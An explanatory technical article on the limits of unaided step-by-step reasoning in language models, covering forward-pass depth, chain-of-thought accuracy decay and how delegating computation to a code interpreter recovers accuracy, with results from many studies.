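# When a language model should hand computation to a tool: the limits of unaided step-by-step reasoning and what external execution recovers

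## Computations that must be done in order, and what a tool call changes

A large language model answers a question by generating text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. This works for a wide range of questions, but models become less accurate as the number of steps grows in computations where each step needs the result of the one before. Examples include running a loop, tracking which card is on top after forty swaps, and calculating a balance after years of compound interest. Accuracy falls even when the model can explain every step correctly.

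The common remedy is to have the model describe the computation and a tool carry it out. A *tool* is a program outside the model that the model can call and whose output it then reads. *Delegation* is handing a computation to a tool instead of working it out in the model's own text. A *code interpreter* is a tool that runs a program the model has written and returns the output. A *ready-made solver*, such as an equation solver or a route planner, is a tool that already contains the algorithm, so the model only supplies the problem.

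### How a model gets from question to answer

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training assistants, explains that a model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on all the tokens before it. Software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a *forward pass* and yields one token.

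In each pass, a model processes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the layer below. Designers fix the number of layers before training, so it is the same whether the next token finishes a greeting or answers a hard sum. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed the trouble models had with step-by-step algorithms at least partly to this limit, because a model that must answer in one pass cannot do more computation for a harder problem.

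Before it answers, however, the model can write out a series of intermediate steps as text and read them back, which is known as a *chain of thought*. Reading back matters because a result computed near the top of the stack of layers comes too late for the layers below to use. Once the model has written the result down, the next pass takes it in at the bottom, so every layer can use it. The text serves as scratch memory, so Nye and colleagues called it a scratchpad. They also pointed out that writing makes the model commit to a definite symbol at each step, which should keep small numerical errors inside the network from building up.

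Their experiments used models far weaker than today's, but they isolate the effect well. They trained models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to add integers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out the carries solved the task. Models that had to give the sum directly failed at every size, and got no sums right at nine and ten digits, which were longer than any in training. Writing out the steps did not always solve the problem. On evaluating small polynomials, it raised the accuracy of a model with 137 billion parameters and four worked examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%.

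A model is *unaided* when it has no tool, whether or not it writes a chain of thought. A figure for unaided accuracy means little unless we know whether the model wrote one.

### Dependent steps, depth and state

The task is to start from x = 7 and apply x → x² + 1 mod 1009 thirty times. Each step squares the number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1009. The first result is 50. Squaring 50 and adding 1 gives 2501, which leaves a remainder of 483. The next values are 211, 126 and 742, and the thirtieth is 887.

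Each application is a *dependent step*, meaning it cannot start until the previous step's result is known. The *depth* of a computation is the number of dependent steps in its longest unavoidable chain, which is thirty here. The *state* is the exact information that must pass from one step to the next, here a single number between 0 and 1008. Other computations have a larger state, such as the order of a shuffled deck or the value of every variable in a program.

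The word "exact" matters in that definition because a small error at one step can greatly change the final answer. If somebody writes 743 instead of 742 at the fifth step, the sixth value becomes 127 instead of 660, and the thirtieth becomes 7 instead of 887. The final error covers most of the range, yet nothing in the later lines looks odd.

Adding thirty numbers takes 29 additions, about as many operations as the running example has steps, but the order hardly matters. Fifteen people could each add one pair at the same time, and repeating this on the subtotals reduces them from fifteen to eight, four, two and one. The computation therefore has a depth of only five rounds. Doubling the list to sixty numbers adds one round, while doubling the applications of the rule from thirty to sixty adds thirty steps.

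One can shorten the chain of thirty steps by tabulating the rule for all 1009 possible values, then combining the table with itself to get a table for two steps, then four, eight and sixteen. Each round then takes roughly a thousand times the work, and the method becomes infeasible if the modulus has hundreds of digits. Following only the one value from 7 still takes thirty steps in sequence.

### Three ways to find the thirtieth value

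A model can answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. It then has to do the whole computation within its layers, holding the running value in its activations. If the computation needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model still outputs a number, but that number is a guess.

The model can also write out every step, with a line such as "742² + 1 = 550565, and 550565 − 545 × 1009 = 660" for each. Each pass then has little to compute, but the model must get thirty squarings and thirty remainders right, copy the running value correctly from each line to the next, and keep count so that it stops at line 30. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey of prompting methods, describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory that grows with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

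Or it can write a short loop and have a code interpreter run it:

```
x = 7
for _ in range(30):
    x = (x * x + 1) % 1009
print(x)
```

The percent sign is Python's notation for the remainder. The program has four lines, and it would still have four if the task required three million applications. The values 50, 483 and 211 never appear in the model's text because the computer holds them only in memory, one after another, in the variable x.

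| Way | What the model must get right | Where the running value is | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | All thirty steps, inside the layers | The network's internal numbers | The answer |
| Write out every step | Each calculation, each copy, the count | The text | Thirty lines |
| Write a loop and have it run | The starting value, the rule, the count, and reading the result | The interpreter's memory | Four lines and the answer |

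Only the loop frees the model from carrying the state. If the model instead called a calculator for each squaring and each remainder, the arithmetic would be right, but the model would still have to copy every result into the next call, thirty times over.

Running the loop in a tool still requires the model to describe the procedure correctly, but this is often easier than carrying it out. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked two models of that time, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Both got it wrong, though both could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Zhang concludes that models of this design cannot execute exact procedures reliably, whatever their size. Such examples cannot support so broad a claim, and models have improved a great deal since. Even so, models can be better at stating a rule than at applying it many times in a row,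 which is why delegation works.

### A tool call, stage by stage

When a language model calls a tool, a separate program, the host, runs it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

1. The host sends the model the question, together with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the form its input must take.
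2. The model writes a request in an agreed format. It names the code interpreter and supplies the four-line loop as input. Then it stops generating.
3. The host takes the code out of the request and has it run, normally in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little harm. The loop takes x through its thirty values and prints 887.
4. The host adds that output to the text, after the model's request, and starts the model again on the whole of it.
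5. The model continues. It can give 887 as its answer or write another request, in which case the cycle repeats.

The model receives the result of a tool's computation as more text to read. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the 50th Fibonacci number writes a loop in the middle of its reasoning, and the digits 12586269025 appear directly below. Lambert explains that because the model does not generate tool output, developers usually leave it out of the training signal, so that the model does not learn to predict what an interpreter will print.

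The host can be the developer's own application, or it can run on the model company's servers, where the whole cycle may finish before the developer sees any response. Engineers call this software around the model a harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour much like the one in the running example, in which the model proposes a procedure and the harness executes it and stores the intermediate states.

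According to *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's guide to its hosted interpreter, the model receives only what a command printed, any error messages, and a code that shows whether it ran successfully. A loop without its final print line would run all thirty steps and return nothing useful. A program that crashes does return an error message, and OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Code Interpreter*, describes models that rewrite and rerun failing code until it works.

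A program can run without raising an error and still compute the wrong thing. If the model writes 29 where it should write 30, the interpreter returns 801 with no warning. This is an *interface error*, a mistake in what the model passes to a tool or in how it reads the result. Delegation removes the errors the model would make in carrying the state, but interface errors remain.

### Where the idea came from

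Two research groups published the method in November 2022. *PAL* (program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) showed a model a few word problems solved as Python programs, had it write a program for a new problem, and used an interpreter to compute the answer. The researchers also examined 25 cases to see why models that reasoned in prose failed when the numbers in a problem got large. In 16 of them, the written reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so the errors were in the arithmetic rather than the plan. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) did much the same, and one of its opening examples was a fifty-step iteration similar to the one above. In both papers, the researchers decided that the model would write a program and prompted it to do so. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) left that decision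 to the model. The researchers had the model insert tool calls into ordinary text, kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained it further on the resulting text. When the trained model signalled a call, the system interrupted it, inserted the tool's response and let it continue. Toolformer's calculator offered only the four basic operations, and the researchers allowed one call per input, so it could not have got far with the thirty steps.

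Code execution is now a standard feature of assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell it to developers as a built-in tool, and it powers file uploads and data analysis in ChatGPT, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*. Anthropic says Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps and answers simple arithmetic directly.

### Two limits on an unaided model

All this machinery is needed because of two separate weaknesses. One is that a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps in a single forward pass, which is all it gets if it must answer at once. Writing the steps out lifts this limit, at least in theory. Zhang cites a proof by Li and colleagues (2024) that a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can use T intermediate steps to solve any problem that a circuit of T logic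 gates can, even if the transformer's depth stays constant.

The other weakness is that a model becomes less reliable over a long written chain. A model that can do every step may still get one wrong, and the chance of an error somewhere in the chain grows with each step. In Chen and colleagues' fifty-step example, if each addition has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of a correct final result is below 1%. They assumed the 90% for illustration, and a better model would still become unreliable, but over a longer chain.

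A model's *horizon*, written d*, is the depth at which its unaided accuracy falls to a chosen level, 50% unless stated otherwise. A model's horizon can be far longer when it is allowed to write out its steps than when it must answer at once.

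## How many dependent steps fit into one forward pass

A model that must answer in one forward pass can complete only a limited number of dependent steps, because each step must finish early enough to leave layers for the next. Theory explains this limit but doesn't give a usable number for real models, so the estimates come from experiments, which find that only a small number of steps fit.

### The bound from circuit theory

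Computer scientists study dependent steps by asking how deep a circuit must be to solve a problem. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, just as separate pairs can be added at the same time when summing thirty numbers.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC0 in one forward pass, according to earlier proofs that Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) draw on in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth *threshold circuits* can solve. These circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. As the input grows, the circuit may get wider, up to a polynomial in the input's size, but not deeper.

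Writing out the steps raises this limit by an amount that depends on the chain's length. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), a chain that grows only logarithmically with the input's length adds little, while one that grows linearly is enough to recognise any pattern that a finite-state machine can.

The TC0 result concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not rule out answering the running example in one forward pass. With a modulus of 1009 there are only 1009 starting values, and a network could in principle store the thirtieth value for each. It would need a separate table for each rule, modulus and number of steps. A model may also fail to learn a problem that is in TC0. Adding two long integers is in TC0, yet the models that Nye and colleagues trained to give sums directly failed at nine digits.

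Showing that a problem is out of reach also requires showing that it lies outside TC0, which for many practical problems rests on a conjecture. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it in a depth that grows much more slowly than the input. They assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems an ordinary computer solves quickly are inherently serial. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells in which eight fixed rules set each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours'. A general shortcut for predicting a cell many rows ahead would imply a shortcut for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Liu and colleagues add that this concerns the worst case. Many instances may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

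In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a different limit that does not depend on such a conjecture. A transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence once the prompt is long enough. However, Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the proof applies only to prompts whose length in tokens is a number with more than 10^34 digits.

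### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written token. They try to put a number on this depth for particular networks.

To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit in which each gate adds or multiplies two numbers, takes the larger or smaller of two, or applies a function to a single number. The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network, among circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that size limit, a table of every possible input and its output would count as a very shallow circuit.

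Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the product, which takes two dependent steps. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products in two rounds and applies the function, which takes four steps. The output needs one round of multiplication and two of addition, which brings the total to nine.

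The same count for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, gives 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. For the largest model, the count is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 to the count, and nearly all the depth comes from the layers.

The figure of 11,662 is an upper bound, not the number of steps Gemma can carry out in one forward pass. The researchers cannot search all possible circuits, so they measure one that works, and another might be much shallower. Their automatic calculator misses some simplifications and gives figures about 28% higher than their calculation by hand for the same models. Each gate also does only a single addition or multiplication, whereas one step of the running example takes a squaring and a remainder. Finally, the bound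 ignores training, which is not guaranteed to produce weights that arrange all those operations into one useful chain.

The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Some experimental models feed their internal numbers back to themselves instead of written tokens, so the bound grows with every hidden step. The same is true of looped models, which reuse their layers.

### Following a path without writing it down

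*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many dependent steps models manage in practice. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length running out from a central node. Suppose the centre is 17 and the branches are 17–4–52–9, 17–31–8–60 and 17–25–2–44. The model receives the individual links in shuffled order, is told that the target is 60, and must name the first node on the path from 17 to 60, which is 31. The surest method is to work backwards from 60 to 8, from 8 to 31 and from 31 to 17. Because the branches look alike and the node numbers are random, a model that cannot trace the path can only guess among the branches.

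The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the final answer. They started at three steps and moved up one step at a time until training failed. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its hidden reasoning and tested it with solved examples in the prompt.

| Model and condition | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers, trained from scratch | 3 |
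| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best models fine-tuned on five steps, then tested on deeper graphs | 8 |
| Model trained to write out the path | 20, the most the researchers tried |

Increasing model size helped far more with the number of branches than with their length. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten branches, which the large models handled easily, but GPT-4o got only two steps deeper than a network with 1.6 million parameters.

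"Above chance" is a weaker standard than the 50% horizon. With examples, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at four steps. At six, its scores correspond to about 83% accuracy on graphs with two branches, where guessing gives 50%, and about 42% on graphs with ten. The OpenAI models were tested on only 100 questions per setting, and GPT-4o was trained on only 100 examples. More training data might have pushed GPT-4o a little further, but a large change is unlikely because the same sudden drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing appeared in the open models, which had far more data.

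### How much is architecture and how much is training

The small transformer still stopped at three steps when Xu and colleagues enlarged it to 16 and then 32 layers, which suggests that the number of layers was not the bottleneck. Models trained directly on six-, seven- or eight-step graphs never beat guessing, yet models trained on five steps could solve some graphs of those depths. So the networks had enough capacity for the computation, but training on the final answer alone did not teach them to do it. Such training gives a model that gets five of six steps right no more credit than one that guesses.

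Models trained in other ways can do more steps in one pass. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and others (2025), in which small transformers trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly in one pass. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, November 2026) reports that an auxiliary training loss, which gives the model a signal for each intermediate step, let models solve at least five times as many steps on the same kind of graph. The "depth ceiling" is therefore a limit of ordinary training, not of what a transformer can do.

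The graph task is also easier for a network with a fixed number of layers than it looks, because the network doesn't have to follow a branch one node at a time. It can join neighbouring links into two-step jumps, then join those into four-step jumps, much as one can combine the table in the running example with itself. An eight-step path then takes three rounds.

If a task has no such shortcut, training cannot create one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method lets a model fit the work of a serial task into a handful of written tokens or hidden steps. Training can still shorten a wordy chain by removing steps that don't depend on earlier ones, but the model must do the remaining steps in order.

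The depth a model reaches with ordinary training matters most for someone building a system, because developers who call a general-purpose model get that depth. Fine-tuning a model to do one known computation without writing out the steps may be possible, but a short program would do the same computation at any depth.

### From graph steps to ordinary questions

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, gives an estimate based on a broader range of tasks than finding paths through star graphs, which few users ask for. The paper is a joint project of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several other groups. The researchers gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and other areas. They used prompts and restrictions on the output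 format to keep the models from writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before the answer.

Ward and colleagues rated each question by how long a person with a calculator, paper and pencil would need. For each model, they fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of that time to find where success fell to 50%. GPT-5.5 reaches that point on questions that would take a person about three minutes. Across the models, this time has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found a doubling time of about 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning.

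The human times are the weakest part. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated the rest. As a check, they also rated difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve each question. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reaches about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days. The two scales agree well enough that the trend is probably real, but the first interval is so wide that any forecast is imprecise. Some questions also test recall more than reasoning, which may overstate the models' reasoning ability. The forced format may understate it, because reasoning models rarely have to answer without thinking.

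Three minutes of human time doesn't correspond to a fixed number of dependent steps, because a question can take a person that long by having many independent parts, which a network can work on in parallel. In the running example, each step depends on the one before. If each squaring and remainder took a person ten seconds on a calculator, thirty of them would take five minutes. That is longer than GPT-5.5's average horizon, and this kind of task is unusually poorly suited to a single pass.

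Models can chain only a few steps in one forward pass when each step requires recalling a fact. A two-hop question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to somebody's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Every model tested was at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures may be too high, because its developer offers no way to switch reasoning off and the testers could only suppress it indirectly. Recall accounts for part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained a table for each hop, and repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two and three hops and got more than three quarters of the four-hop questions right.

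### Filler tokens

Gemini and Opus 4 got those scores with the help of a count from 1 to 300, placed in the prompt between the question and the answer. Tokens like these, which carry no information about the problem, are called *filler tokens*. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones.

*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2023 study that found no gain from filler tokens and 2024 experiments in which models learned to use them on artificial tasks, given detailed supervision. Ryan Greenblatt tested a range of later models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, and stating the problem five times did the same. On generated arithmetic expressions with five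 to seven operations, the gain was larger, from 47% to 59%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gained nothing.

Filler also has uneven effects on other models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 on small systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%, and that of Kimi K2 from 18.4% to 36.4%. It helped only when it came between the question and the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that, with Qwen3-235B, every type of filler helped on a variable-counting task and none helped on arithmetic. On multiplication, counting in Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, while listing animals or colours reduced accuracy to nearly zero. No filler matched a written chain of thought.

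Filler tokens most likely help by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. Every position passes through the same fixed stack of layers, and a filler token such as a dot does not record an intermediate result for the next pass to use. Filler should therefore help least when the steps form one long chain.

### Short answers against written steps

Kurtulush's August 2026 study tested three open models without hidden reasoning on standard benchmarks: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each model had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning in the other.

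Written steps raised every model's score by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K (school math word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They added 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions. Kurtulush had predicted that written reasoning would do harm on the knowledge questions, but it did not. Some of these well-known questions may have been in the models' training data, which would raise the scores without written steps and hide an effect.

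The most useful result sorts the GSM8K problems by how many calculator steps their solutions take. These are the figures for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B:

| Calculator steps | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

This model has a horizon of about three steps when it answers directly. When it writes out its steps, its accuracy hardly changes over this range, although the last row covers only 14 problems. These problems are short, and accuracy does decay over longer written chains. Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems to test whether the models were recalling answers, and the gap between direct and step-by-step accuracy stayed about as large.

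Written steps lowered a model's score sharply in one case. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model fell 28.7 points, from 74.4% to 45.7%, while the 8-billion model gained 9.1 points and the 32-billion model gained 23.2. Kurtulush does not explain the loss. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens, enough to write a whole function, so the comparison was between writing code immediately and explaining first. A weak model that can already write the function may do worse if it discusses it first. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages matter less than the pattern across depth.

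### What a model should not answer at once

A model should never have to answer immediately when the result depends on carrying an exact state through more than two or three steps. Examples include repeating a rule like the one in the running example, predicting what a loop will print, calculating a balance after a series of payments and rate changes, finding the order of a list after several swaps, and following a chain of references between records. The same applies to multi-stage word problems, even when each stage is easy.

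Some current models do better than this rule predicts. GPT-5.4 solved four-step graphs almost perfectly when the prompt included examples. But a developer seldom knows how deep the next question will be, and a wrong answer to a question beyond the horizon looks like a right one. Adding examples, repeating the question and adding filler are easy ways to raise accuracy near the horizon, but questions beyond it still need written steps or a tool.

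It is also easy to force an immediate answer by accident, for example by asking for "only the number", using an output format with a single field for the result, or turning reasoning off to save time and money. Asking for a verdict before an explanation has the same effect, because the model has already written the verdict when it starts the explanation. Putting the field for the working before the field for the answer easily fixes this.

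Recalling a fact, sorting a message into a category or picking the relevant passage from a document usually takes few or no dependent steps. For these tasks, Kurtulush's results suggest that writing out steps does little except make the response longer.

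## How accuracy falls as the written chain gets longer

How fast accuracy falls as a written chain gets longer depends on the model's error rate at each step and on whether that rate stays constant.

### A constant error at every step

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, regardless of what happened earlier, and never corrects a mistake. It then gets all d steps right with probability (1 − e)^d. In the thirty-step running example, the chance of a correct chain is 21% if the error rate per step is 5%, 74% if it is 1%, and 97% if it is 0.1%.

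Accuracy falls to one half when (1 − e)^d = 0.5, which gives a horizon of ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps. For small error rates this is about 0.69/e, so a 1% error rate gives a horizon of 69 steps and a 0.1% error rate gives 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a gain that looks negligible on a single-step test can therefore matter a great deal. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score but makes the horizon about ten times longer.

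### Mazes, grids and variables

Some benchmark results fit this formula fairly well. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) gave models a written description of a maze, listing which rooms connect, which doors are locked, and where the keys are. The model had to write every action that takes a character to the goal, and a run succeeded only if the whole sequence was right. The researchers varied L, the number of actions in the solution, and fitted the curve exp(−L/L₀) to the success rate, where L₀ is the length at which success has dropped to about 37%.

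This is the constant-error formula in another form, with e = 1 − exp(−1/L₀). The fitted L₀ runs from 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to 85.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini's L₀ gives an error rate of about 1.2% per action and a 50% horizon of 59 actions. Llama's gives an error rate of about 46% per action, so it fails about half the time on a maze with one action. GPT-5, which came out while the researchers were finishing the paper, showed the same pattern of decline.

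The fit is only approximate. For mazes of 40 to 60 actions, the curve gives Gemini a success rate between 50% and 63%, but it solved more than 70% in a separate run. The mazes also test route planning as well as exact bookkeeping, and the most common failure was leaving out a necessary action, such as fetching a key. When the researchers added as many misleading facts as useful ones, Gemini's success rate fell to about 20% on paths of the same length. The 1.2% error rate therefore applies to one kind of maze and one prompt.

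The horizon can vary even more between tasks than this suggests. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three tasks at depths from 5 to 50. In the first task, the model tracks seven variables through a series of shifts and sums. In the second, it rotates, shifts and swaps the contents of a three-by-three grid. The third involves ten agents who form alliances and rivalries, and each new link can affect many other pairs. The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the horizon that the constant-error formula implies.

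| Task | Fitted chance of getting a step right | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Seven variables | 98.7% | 53 steps |
| Three-by-three grid | 92.9% | 9 steps |
| Alliances among ten agents | 86.3% | 5 steps |

The same model's horizon differs by a factor of ten across tasks. The alliance task has the largest state, because the model must keep every pairwise relation consistent, and an error in one link spreads to every relation that depends on it. The five models together failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts at the alliance task.

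Chapra and colleagues report that a constant error rate explains more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on the variable and grid tasks. The fitted formula matches Claude's results well on the variable task but poorly on the grid task, where Claude scored 25% at ten steps against a predicted 48%, and 10% at fifty steps against a predicted 2.5%. Each score comes from only forty problems, but the gap at ten steps is larger than chance would usually produce. Luck may explain part of the higher-than-predicted accuracy on long chains, since 14.5% of correct answers across the benchmark followed a chain that contained a wrong step.

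### Whether the error rate stays the same

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which each step is trivial, so that any decline in accuracy must come from the length of the chain. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and writes the new total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, had less than a 50% chance of being error-free after 15 turns. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

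Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both large and small models. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contains its earlier ones. One possible cause is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going.

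Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that did not think first, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Other experiments also suggest that the length of the history matters, apart from the difficulty of each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested models on single moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and found that the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) cut the early steps from a state-tracking problem and started the model from the more complicated state that those steps would have produced.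 Accuracy improved, so the growing complexity of the state cannot be the only reason accuracy declines.

Models can also lose count of the steps in a long procedure. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares procedures of 5 steps with procedures of 95. The share of outputs that carried out the right number of steps fell by 57 and 54 percentage points in the two worst-affected models and stayed fairly stable in others. Almost all of the drop came from outputs with too few steps. Writing the count out seems to help. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an explicit written counter without error, whereas the model in an earlier experiment by Pai and Xian (2026) made errors in an implicit count.

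A constant error rate is therefore a useful first estimate that tends to be too optimistic for long chains.

### The permutation puzzle

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, ICML 2026) is the most detailed attempt to model a growing error rate. Its main task is a permutation puzzle in which a language model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must rearrange it into a given order by swapping neighbours. For example, it can turn 2 4 1 3 into 1 2 3 4 by swapping the middle pair to get 2 1 4 3, then the first pair to get 1 2 4 3, then the last pair. The paper gives this puzzle a depth of three because no shorter solution exists.

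Counting every swap as a step overstates the depth of the computation, because swaps of separate pairs can happen at the same time. A standard method can sort sixteen items within sixteen rounds, even when that takes sixty swaps. But a model that writes one swap per line has to carry the list through all sixty lines, so the swap count is a fair measure of how long the written chain must be.

The researchers generated 5,000 puzzles with depths from 1 to 60 and tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They graded an answer by applying the model's swaps to the starting list and checking the final order. Any valid path counted, even a longer one. Besides a condition with an exact solver, in which every model did far better, there were four ways of working without a tool:

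- **Free chain of thought.** The model shows the list after each swap.
- **Correct length supplied.** The prompt also states the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle.
- **Longer reasoning encouraged.** The prompt tells the model to take as many steps as it needs and not to rush.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length, then gave it the free prompt.

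GPT-4o's accuracy fell steadily with depth under every prompt:

| Depth | Free chain of thought | Correct length supplied | Longer reasoning encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 65.3% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 43.7% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 26.2% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| Above 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 6.8% |

### An error rate that grows with depth

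Guo and colleagues describe this decline with an error rate that rises by the same amount at every step. Their fit for GPT-4o is

e(d) = 0.02 + 0.001d

so the model has a 2.1% chance of a mistake at step 1, 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. These are rates for a chain that has been correct up to that point. The chance that all d steps are right is the product of the chances for each step:

(1 − e(1)) × (1 − e(2)) × … × (1 − e(d))

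Because 1 − x is never larger than exp(−x), this product is at most the exponential of minus the sum of the error rates. The constant part of the sum is 0.02d. The growing part is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + d), which equals 0.0005d(d + 1), or roughly 0.0005d². So the chance of an error-free chain is at most

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

The horizon is the depth d at which this bound equals one half, so 0.0005d² + 0.02d = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Solving for d gives −20 + √(400 + 1386), or about 22 steps. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, the horizon would be about 35 steps. Across all twelve models, measured accuracy crosses 50% at depths ranging from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini.

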